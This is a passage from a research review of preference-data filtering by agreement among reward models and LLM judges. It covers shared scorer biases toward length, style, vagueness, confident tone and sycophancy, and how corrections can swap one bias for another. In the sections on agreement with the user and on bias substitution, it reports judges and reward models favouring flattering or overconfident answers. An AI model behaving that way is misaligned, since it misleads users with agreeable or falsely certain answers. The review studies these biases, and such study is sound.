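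Some of those answers may not have been clearly wrong. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority label of the 100 annotators, and in the 51 cases where all nine judges missed that label, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Most of these cases came from the third of items that annotators disagreed on most. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67.

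On RewardBench the concern is wrong reference labels, because they raise phi more when judges are accurate. If 3% of the labels were wrong, two judges that were actually 95% accurate and erred independently would both appear to fail on most of the mislabeled pairs, and their phi would be 0.33. With judges that were 70% accurate, the same bad labels would produce a phi of only 0.02. Wrong labels could therefore explain some of the 0.44 phi on RewardBench.

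Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators, depending on the dataset. The formula for the effective number converts this to an average phi of 0.08 to 0.16, far below the judges' 0.33 to 0.39. But the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and draws ten labels afresh for every item, so it describes ten unrelated people. A small team trained on the same guidelines could well err together more often. Careless mistakes also lower phi, so a low value is not proof that people bring different insights.

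Models' errors are also more correlated than people's in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Correlations should be higher in forecasting than on preference pairs, however, because a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

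In all four of Kohli's tasks, the judges choose from two or three options. Judges that score long open-ended answers might share fewer errors, or more. Several of the nine models are also well behind today's best, although Chen's results suggest that newer models still share errors.

### Evidence on reward models

Nearly all of these figures come from models that answered questions, rated résumés or followed a judging prompt. There is much less evidence on reward models, and the best is still Skywork's human check, which did not produce a figure for error correlation.

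Afrin and Shihab provide the most direct measurement of shared error. They had four reward models (two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral) score responses from two small language models. The four were equivalent to 1.56 independent reward models on one set of responses and 1.49 on the other, which implies an average error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56. Pairs of DeBERTa models were equivalent to only 1.09 to 1.16 independent models, which implies a correlation of 0.72 to 0.84.

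Taken at face value, these correlations are higher than those of Kohli's judges, but they are probably overestimates. Afrin and Shihab had no human scores for the responses, so they measured errors against another reward model, built on Llama. Their proof implies that noise in this reference looks like error the models share. If four reward models erred independently and the reference was as noisy as each of them, the apparent correlation would be 0.5 and the four would seem equivalent to only 1.6 independent models, which is close to the published result. Choosing another reference may not help, since two possible references from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

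Other work measures agreement among reward models, which is easier than measuring their errors but reveals little about those errors. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compared how several public reward models and one based on written criteria ranked the same responses. On responses from two of the three language models tested, the criteria-based model agreed with the public models about as closely as they agreed with each other. The paper warns that closer agreement is not necessarily desirable, because models trained on preference data can all reward flattery.

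Reward models do have some individual error, as the spread among the ten models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* showed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found consistent differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. A panel built on several base models should therefore have fewer shared errors than one built on a single base model, but the study did not measure how many fewer.

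Adding LLM judges to a panel of reward models may not help with the pairs that most need it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that both kinds of scorer matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed or when the responses were of similar quality. Reward models and judges may err on different pairs within this group, in which case an agreement filter would drop many of them. Testing this would require computing phi between reward models and judges on a large set of pairs with carefully checked human labels, which no one seems to have published yet.

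## Which mistakes scorers share and where these come from

An error correlation measures how often scorers go wrong together, but not what causes the errors. To find the cause, researchers change one feature of a response, such as its length, keep the rest as constant as they can, and see which version each scorer scores higher. Nobody seems to have measured such biases in the pairs that an agreement filter keeps, so the filter's effect on them has to be inferred from how single scorers behave.

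### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For length, the procedure was:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to make it longer and change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the longer version to make it shorter again.
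4. The scorer compares the results of steps 2 and 3.

Comparing the longer answer with the original would mix the effect of length with other effects of rewriting. After step 3, both answers are rewrites, so most of those other effects should cancel out.

The researchers tested four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choices.

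Some of those majorities are unreliable. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. The annotators scored below that on both length (71.9%) and sycophancy (74.1%). For these two features, the overall rate at which people chose each version is more reliable than the majority on any single pair.

### Length

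The reward models picked the longer answer in 60.1% of the length pairs, and people did so in 33.7%.

Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct solutions to school maths problems above incorrect ones. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in one version and 477 in a padded version, and the incorrect ones averaged 184.

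| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |

On this task, the DeBERTa model rewards length and hardly anything else. The other four models penalise padding so much that they more often score a wrong answer higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the earlier bias towards length. However, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote the padding, so some of the padded solutions may have been worse. Filtering by agreement among the four newer models would favour wrong labels that reward brevity, because all four share the reversed bias.

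Suppose all the scorers in a filter share a bias toward longer responses. Each picks the better response 90% of the time when it is longer, but only 60% when it is shorter. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the longer response is better in 500 and the shorter one in the other 500, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. The filter keeps a pair if every scorer agrees with its label, and the scorers' errors are independent within each group.

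| Label | Before filtering | Kept by three scorers | Kept by nine scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, longer response chosen | 400 | 291.6 | 155.0 |
| Correct, shorter response chosen | 400 | 86.4 | 4.0 |
| Wrong, longer response chosen | 100 | 6.4 | 0.03 |
| Wrong, shorter response chosen | 100 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

With three scorers, a wrong label is 64 times as likely to pass the filter if it favours the longer response (0.4³ against 0.1³). The filter still works well by one measure, cutting the share of wrong labels from 20% to 1.7%.

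The larger effect is on the correct labels. Three scorers drop 78% of those that favour the shorter response and 27% of those that favour the longer one. As a result, the longer response is the chosen one in 78% of the kept pairs, up from 50% of the original pairs. With nine scorers, that share rises to 97%. A model trained on these pairs could learn that longer is better even though almost every label is correct. Counting how often the longer response wins would reveal this problem, which the precision of the kept pairs does not measure.

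This is arithmetic on invented accuracies, not an experiment. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes the same danger for reward models that help select training data. It proposes training those models on data balanced for length, with an added length penalty.

### Formatting and style

The reward models picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people picked it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. This is hardly an error when judged against human preferences. Neither an agreement filter nor a check by ordinary annotators would remove these labels, which is a problem only if the developer doesn't want so many lists.

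RM-Bench is a better test because it varies style and content separately. On its easy questions, unlike its hard ones, the response with better content also has the more attractive style. The scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2* therefore imply how often a reward model would approve a wrong label of each kind:

| Reward model | Wrong label favours the attractive style | Wrong label favours the plain style |
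|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B (older) | 57.9% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 70B | 52.2% | 7.8% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 46.0% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 13.5% | 3.0% |

All four scorers are four to seven times as likely to approve a wrong label when it favours the attractive style as when it favours the plain one, including the newest, which makes far fewer mistakes overall. Suppose a filter kept only the labels that the first three all approved. If their errors were independent within each kind of pair, the filter would keep 14% of the wrong labels that favour attractive style and 0.07% of those that favour plain style. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, it would keep 46% and 8%. In both cases, wrong labels that favour attractive style would make up a larger share of the wrong labels after filtering than before.

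Some of these cues also appear in the data that developers use to choose their scorers. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that separate chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. Markdown headers were a cue in the factuality questions, and a teacherly opening was a cue in the maths questions. Only the questions about following precise instructions had no significant cue among 95 candidates. A developer who picks a panel by its RewardBench 2 scores may therefore choose scorers that rely on the same cues.

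### Agreement with the user

LLM judges strongly favor flattering answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, they picked the more agreeable answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and less than that for reward models. Filtering by agreement among LLM judges alone would therefore increase the share of sycophantic answers in the preferred data. Including reward models on the panel would lead to more disagreement, so the filter would drop some of those answers.

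Reward models sometimes prefer a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could already answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five reward models then preferred the user's answer in 24% (Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. All five would agree on the user's wrong answer in at most about 24% of cases, and in about 1% if their errors were independent. The actual rate depends on how much their errors overlap, which the study did not measure.

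### Vagueness and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues included a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. One answer named specific types of model and explained their strengths. The other covered objectives, data, applications and challenges only vaguely. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

Across all the vagueness pairs, the reward models picked the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. They picked the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people did so only 20.9% of the time. On both features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The judges also favoured vague answers more than people did.

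An agreement filter would probably concentrate both biases. If an annotator correctly prefers a specific answer to a vague one, several scorers are likely to score the vague one higher, and the filter drops the pair. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge, so this result in particular needs repeating with outside experts.

### Expressed confidence

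Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this opening and the wrong one did not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models.

The reward models preferred direct answers to hedged ones, which is reasonable when the answer is correct but not when it is wrong. Given the same wrong answer with and without a hedge, they mostly preferred the version without it in 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and dataset. On the maths questions, none of the four newer models chose the hedged wrong answer more than 5.6% of the time.

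A filter seems more likely to concentrate this bias than any of the others, because all five reward models are strongly biased in the same direction. A panel would most often reject correct labels on pairs that teach a model to admit uncertainty.

### Position

An LLM judge that compares two responses can favour whichever comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed every pair in both orders to judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). The judges picked the first response 77.8% of the time. Swapping the order reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% of pairs for Gemma.

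Random noise can't explain why a judge's two verdicts differ more than 50% of the time. If a judge independently picks the response it considers better with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The judges tested were compressed versions of models from 2024, and current judges may be more consistent.

Developers can remove position bias more easily than any of the others. If the chosen response always comes first, the judges will approve many labels whether or not those labels are right. Shuffling the order once and showing every judge the same order is not enough, because the judges still share the error on each pair. If each judge gets its own random order, the bias becomes individual error and shows up as disagreement. If each judge sees both orders, the effect cancels, but many verdicts turn into ties.

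Reward models score one response at a time, so the order of responses within a pair can't affect them. However, Fein and colleagues found that the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the position of the correct option. When the options appeared in a sentence, DeBERTa favoured the last and the four newer models favoured the first, so a panel of those four would share this bias on such prompts.

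### Text from particular models

It is hard to tell whether a judge favours its own model family or that family's responses are just better. Qwen's judge supported Qwen's responses far more than other families' responses, but Qwen's responses were also the strongest in the study. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The corresponding difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama.

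Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was more predictable to them, and adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but it found no such bias in Llama and Mistral judges.

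Reward models share some preferences. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of that model's writing, compared with the other models, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this could be a preference for good answers, if Qwen2.5-7B also assigns high probability to good answers. The reward models disagreed about text typical of Llama 2, which DeBERTa rewarded and the three Skywork models penalised.

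Family bias is thus one of the few errors that a mixed panel should remove, since judges from different families favour different responses and will disagree. A panel from one family would concentrate the bias. Neither panel would remove the judges' shared preference for Qwen-like text.

### Why correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers can try to correct each scorer before it joins a panel. Fein and colleagues feed a reward model answers with and without a feature and average its internal state over each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then remove the part of any internal state h that points in this direction, before the model turns it into a score:

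h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction method worked very well for hedged answers. It brought the average loss of accuracy from between 9 and 31 points to within 4 points of zero for all five reward models. It also raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. Position bias shrank less consistently. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the corrections for length, uncertainty and position were combined.

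The method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user. On the maths questions, the corrected AllenAI model favoured users' wrong answers more often than before (88.7% instead of 75.6%). On questions it had got wrong, it accepted a correct suggestion far less often (27.6% instead of 96.3%). Agreeing with the user is often right, so a reward model's preference for agreement can't simply be removed. Fein and colleagues think that preferences for particular models' styles are similarly hard to separate from quality.

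Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. It fell by 3.4 points on length, which is within the margin of error, and rose slightly on structure and sycophancy.

Even a correction that works may create a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork-V2 Llama reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty:

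- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended.
- The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and distinguished right from wrong answers less well.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Confidence probably rose because reward models already score hedges lower, and the penalty lowers the score further for the words they add. It is less clear why accuracy fell, and the rise in confidence may not be the cause.

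Length is also connected to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people on a Reddit forum who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged these people to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

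The same thing could happen in a filter, though no one appears to have tested it. If a developer applies the same length penalty to every scorer, the scorers will share any errors it causes. The filter would keep fewer padded answers but might drop even more of the pairs in which the preferred answer honestly expresses uncertainty.

Corrections that appear to work on average can also fail on individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias, which estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts together. It cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them depended on length more strongly than before. A filter compares only responses to the same prompt, so the bias within prompts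 is the one that would affect it.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed test set can separate a successful correction from a substitution. They keep the test set, the reward model and the correction the same and vary only the language model that training starts from. Every test score stays the same, but the trained model improves in some cases and in others gets worse or acquires a different bias. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need to measure the other features in the trained model's own responses. None of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

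### Where the shared mistakes come from

One source of shared mistakes is the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten leading reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores they gave to possible one-word answers. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, before any training on preferences.

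Preference data weakens this inheritance but may not remove it. When the researchers trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped changing. About 100,000 pairs were enough to make that gap small, but the gap between a Qwen reward model and the other two remained. One-word answers are very different from real responses, so the effect on ordinary preference pairs could be much smaller.

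Overlapping training data is probably a more important cause of shared mistakes than a common base model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data. That count doesn't separate the two causes. But the two older Skywork models had different base models and very probably the same training pairs, and requiring them to agree didn't help. Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, had also all learned from the same Skywork collection.

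Many of the labels in such collections come from a few language models. If those models prefer flattery as strongly as the judges did, every reward model trained on their labels can learn the same preference. This is plausible, but none of these studies trained otherwise identical reward models on human and LLM labels to see which biases came from the labeller.

Human annotators also contribute biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one response in a pair contained a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers treat these as human choices, although models labelled some of the pairs in the collection. Training seems to exaggerate such tendencies. In the controlled pairs, the five features they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

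Annotators' biases are the hardest to detect because every scorer trained on their labels may share them, and new human labels collected to check the filter may contain them too.

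## What models trained on agreed pairs gain

Several research teams have compared models trained on filtered data with models trained on the original data, and those trained on filtered data usually perform better. It is much less clear that agreement among reward models is the reason, because filtering also shrinks the dataset and changes its mix of prompts. The reward model used to score the results is also often closely related to those used for filtering.

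### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

The broadest comparison is PrefCleanBench, the benchmark by Yeh and Li. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and on the original. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to 200 test prompts. This gives a win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data won or drew. A reward model outside the voting committee, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, also scored the answers, which gives these average rewards:

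| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six object | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip if all six object | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
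| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of the reward models reject gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. When GPT-4o was the judge, this method had win-tie rates of 65% to 77%, but it came first only on HelpSteer2, with 75%. On HH-RLHF it reached 70.5%, while keeping only complex prompts reached 76%. With 200 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about six points, so the order of the leading methods could easily be due to chance.

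Win-tie rates also make methods look better than they are. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each gets a win-tie rate of 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, although ten of them lowered the average reward.

Removing pairs worked better than flipping their labels. Five of the methods for spotting bad labels had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the labels on such pairs doesn't help. Some of the other rejected pairs had correct labels, which flipping would make wrong.

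On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing a pair only if all six models disagree with its label cut the reward almost in half, while removing a pair if a majority disagree raised it by a third. Cleaner labels can't easily explain both results, because the first rule removes a subset of the pairs that the second removes. Training on this dataset may be unstable, and the tables give one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs. Both rules also keep a pair when three of the six models disagree with its label, so the benchmark doesn't test keeping only the pairs whose labels all six models agree with.

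Smaller changes, such as removing a different share of the pairs, also moved the scores a lot. Yeh and Li got rewards of 5.66, 6.53, 6.40 and 6.54 when they removed the 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs with the smallest average margins. The majority rule's gains of 0.14 on UltraFeedback and 0.33 on HelpSteer2 are small compared with the 0.87 difference between removing 10% and 20%. Its gains of 1.29 on HH-RLHF and 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF are larger than that difference, which makes them harder to dismiss.

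Results with four other base models, from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5-7B, fit this reading. Majority removal raised the reward in all eight tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight on the other two datasets. With seven other training algorithms in place of DPO, it raised the reward in 26 of 28 tests.

Label noise doesn't obviously explain why those two datasets gain most, since Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Both datasets contain many requests for harmful content. Yeh and Li suggest that when both responses are harmful, a single judge picks one at random and keeps the pair half the time, while a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove it. But if six models voted at random, four or more would object only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge. The explanation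 works only if the reward models tend to object to the same pairs.

The benchmark also has no control for dataset size. The complex-prompt method keeps 6,000 of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF without using the responses, yet it achieved more than half of the majority rule's gain in reward. Perhaps complex prompts are better training material, or a short DPO run does less damage than a long one. Training on 6,000 random pairs would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

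### How close the marking scorer is to the committee

URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B was not on the committee, but it is on the RewardBench leaderboard, and Yeh and Li picked the committee from the top of that leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that most of the top models there share a base model or have very similar training data. If URM and the committee both give vague answers high scores, for example, removing pairs in which the vaguer answer was rejected will raise URM's reward whether or not people like the result.

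Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models. One, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, is from the same family as the committee's QRM-Gemma-2-27B. It ranked majority removal first on two datasets, but on UltraFeedback it scored the model trained on uncleaned data above all 13 trained on cleaned data. The other, OffsetBias, comes from a project on reducing scorers' biases. It ranked majority removal first on all four datasets, which is mildly reassuring.

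GPT-4o is a more independent evaluator of the voting methods. It was also one of the cleaners, but its ratings did not favour models trained on data it had cleaned by removal, which got win-tie rates of just 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. However, GPT-4o and URM sometimes give opposite results. With the training algorithm CPO on HelpSteer2, majority removal lowered the URM reward from 6.92 to 4.31, while GPT-4o gave the same model a win-tie rate of 70.5%. Human judges would have to settle which was right. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against human judgement on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and report high agreement, but they don't give the figure.

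### HH-Clean and its single-model rival

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used the votes of the eight-model committee on HH-RLHF to build a cleaned version called HH-Clean. They flipped the pairs whose label no model supported, removed the harmlessness pairs whose label one to three models supported, and kept everything else. A Llama-3-8B model trained on the result won or tied against the original on 77 of 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. URM gave these average rewards:

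| Cleaning method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Remove labels no model supports | 5.49 |
| Remove labels at most three models support | 7.14 |
| Flip labels at most three models support | 7.40 |
| HH-Clean | 7.32 |
| Remove labels one reward model rejects | 7.22 |
| Remove labels GPT-4o rejects | 6.53 |

One reward model did almost as well as eight. It was the committee member that agreed most often with the HH-RLHF labels rather than a random pick, but a developer could choose a model the same way. The tailored recipe also did slightly worse than the crude rule of flipping every label with weak support.

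These small differences don't mean much. Yeh and Li used the same base model and dataset, and the same scorer for evaluation, yet their model trained on uncleaned data scored 6.00 instead of 5.30. If the training set-up alone can move the baseline by 0.7, the committee's 0.1 lead over its best member is no evidence that the committee is better.

Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. They seem to have tested each model on its own version of the test set. If so, part of the rise could come from the cleaned test set being easier.

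### One model playing three scorers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, describe DMAPO, which filters far more aggressively. It works on single responses:

1. Mistral-7B-Instruct writes four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, or 54,236 in all.
2. Qwen3-8B scores each response from 1 to 10 three times, with separate prompts for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness.
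3. Qwen3-8B reads the response a fourth time as a critic and deducts up to 0.15 from all three scores if it finds flaws.
4. The gate marks a response as desirable if all three scores are at least 7, and as undesirable if all three are at most 4. In both cases the variance of the scores must be below 2.5. It discards everything else.
5. Mistral trains on the surviving responses with KTO, which needs no pairs.

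The gate keeps 1,871 responses, or 3.45%, split almost evenly between desirable and undesirable. Yao and colleagues compared this set with several others using MT-Bench (80 questions, with answers scored out of 10 by GPT-4o) and IFEval (541 prompts with instructions that a program can check).

| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 0 | 7.41 | 52.7% |
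| Random responses | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2% |
| Gate without the variance limit | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6% |
| Random subset of the row above | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3% |
| Full DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3% |

These controls are better than most in this field because three of them match DMAPO's data size exactly. DMAPO beats them all, and the IFEval result doesn't depend on a judge's ratings. But the gain over the base model on MT-Bench is only 0.09 points. The single-scorer control is also weak because it takes the 1,871 examples with the highest helpfulness scores, which leaves it with no bad examples, while half of DMAPO's set is bad examples. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of showing the model what to avoid.

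The gain seems to come from the critic rather than from agreement among the three scorers. Without the critic, the gate keeps 2,043 responses and the trained model scores 7.24, below the base model. Filtering with only two of the scorers had already given 7.22. The critic's small deductions remove just 172 responses and raise the score from 7.24 to 7.50.

If the scores are whole numbers, as in the paper's examples, a deduction of 0.15 can exclude only responses whose lowest score is exactly 7, and a deduction of 0.05 would exclude the same ones. It is odd, then, that MT-Bench rises from 7.37 to 7.50 as the maximum deduction goes from 0.05 to 0.15. It is also odd that dropping the variance limit more than doubles the set, because three whole-number scores between 7 and 10 can break the limit only in the combinations 7, 7, 10 and 7, 10, 10 (and likewise 1, 1, 4 and 1, 4, 4 at the low end).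 Yao and colleagues explain neither result, so the ablations need an independent repeat before anyone builds on them.

The comparisons with other training methods look stronger. On 200 prompts from a separate collection of real chats, GPT-4o preferred DMAPO's answer 50.5% of the time and the answer from SimPO, a relative of DPO, 26.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar margins on 129 held-out prompts. But SimPO was trained on 10,000 existing pairs, while DMAPO was trained on Mistral's own responses, so the difference could be due to the filter or to the source of the text. Neither judge compared DMAPO with the base model or with the size-matched controls.

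However, DMAPO lowered the MT-Bench maths score from 6.45 to 5.70, while ordinary KTO on 20,000 unfiltered responses lowered it only to 6.00. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness prompt penalises long derivations, and they point out that the source data contains little maths. When they repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, slightly below the base model's 7.85. All the other training methods scored lower than DMAPO.

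When the method is used with ordinary preference pairs, the trained model scores below the base model on MT-Bench. The surviving responses form 742 pairs, each with one desirable and one undesirable response. Mistral scored 7.35 after DPO on these pairs and 7.38 after SimPO, compared with 7.08 after DPO on 10,000 standard pairs. The SimPO model did slightly better than the base model in a length-adjusted comparison with an older OpenAI model's answers (a win rate of 93.8% against 93.2%), but that gap is about as large as the spread between training runs.

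DMAPO is better described as a filter for one model's strong judgments than as a test of agreement, because Qwen3-8B does all the scoring. The three prompts cover different qualities, so agreement among them doesn't provide a second opinion on any one quality. If Qwen3-8B treats a false statement as true, the factuality prompt and the critic will probably both miss the error. The prompts also don't seem to separate the qualities very well, because the three scores were identical for at least half of the responses.

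A model's strong preferences may still be a useful signal, and other models share many of them. When Yao and colleagues replaced Qwen with Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini, the selected set overlapped with the original by 71% and 75% respectively, and the MT-Bench score stayed at about 7.45. They did not test a panel in which Qwen, Llama and GPT-4o-mini all had to agree.

### Speech restoration

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner version of the single-scorer comparison in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, using models that repair noisy or distorted recordings. They built about 80,000 pairs of repaired versions and kept a pair only if one version scored better on every metric. NISQA predicts how good the speech sounds, DNSMOS rates distortion and noise, SpeechBERTScore compares the content with the clean original, and a speaker-recognition model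 checks that the voice is still the same. Unlike a chatbot panel, this panel is partly tied to a known reference, because the content check uses the clean original.

The table shows one of the three models they tuned with DPO, which generates sound piece by piece. Higher is better throughout.

| Metrics that chose the pairs | NISQA | DNSMOS overall | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
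| No tuning | 4.556 | 3.294 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| All, unanimously | 4.850 | 3.331 | 0.803 | 0.904 |
| NISQA only | 4.810 | 3.300 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| DNSMOS only | 4.600 | 3.317 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| SpeechBERTScore only | 4.612 | 3.291 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Speaker similarity only | 4.577 | 3.285 | 0.792 | 0.901 |

Tuning on NISQA alone made the speech sound better but moved its content slightly further from the original. Tuning on the unanimous pairs improved all four metrics, and on three of them the resulting model beat the one tuned on that metric alone. Perhaps a version that wins on every metric tends to win by a larger margin, which would make the pairs less noisy.

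The results were more mixed for a second model, AnyEnhance. Training on pairs chosen by a single metric gave the highest score on that metric, although the unanimous pairs still gave the best balance across metrics. The unanimous row for AnyEnhance also repeats the figures from the main experiment, which used 69,456 pairs, so the data sizes may not match. The unanimous set for the model in the table had about 3,400 pairs.

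All of these scores come from the metrics that chose the pairs. Zhang and colleagues also had ten people, mostly speech researchers, judge each pair of recordings, but only to compare tuned models with untuned ones. The listeners did not compare the model trained on unanimous pairs with one trained on pairs chosen by a single metric. The tuned models won up to 54.5% of comparisons on speech and between 30.3% and 48.5% on singing. A win rate below 50% is an improvement only if enough of the other comparisons were ties.

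Tuning a speech enhancement model on a single metric can be enough to produce speech that listeners prefer. In *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025), 20 listeners heard 30 utterances and clearly preferred the tuned model to the untuned one. Developers can also train on metrics without building preference pairs. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* describes reinforcement learning on three metrics at once, with state-of-the-art results on a standard benchmark.

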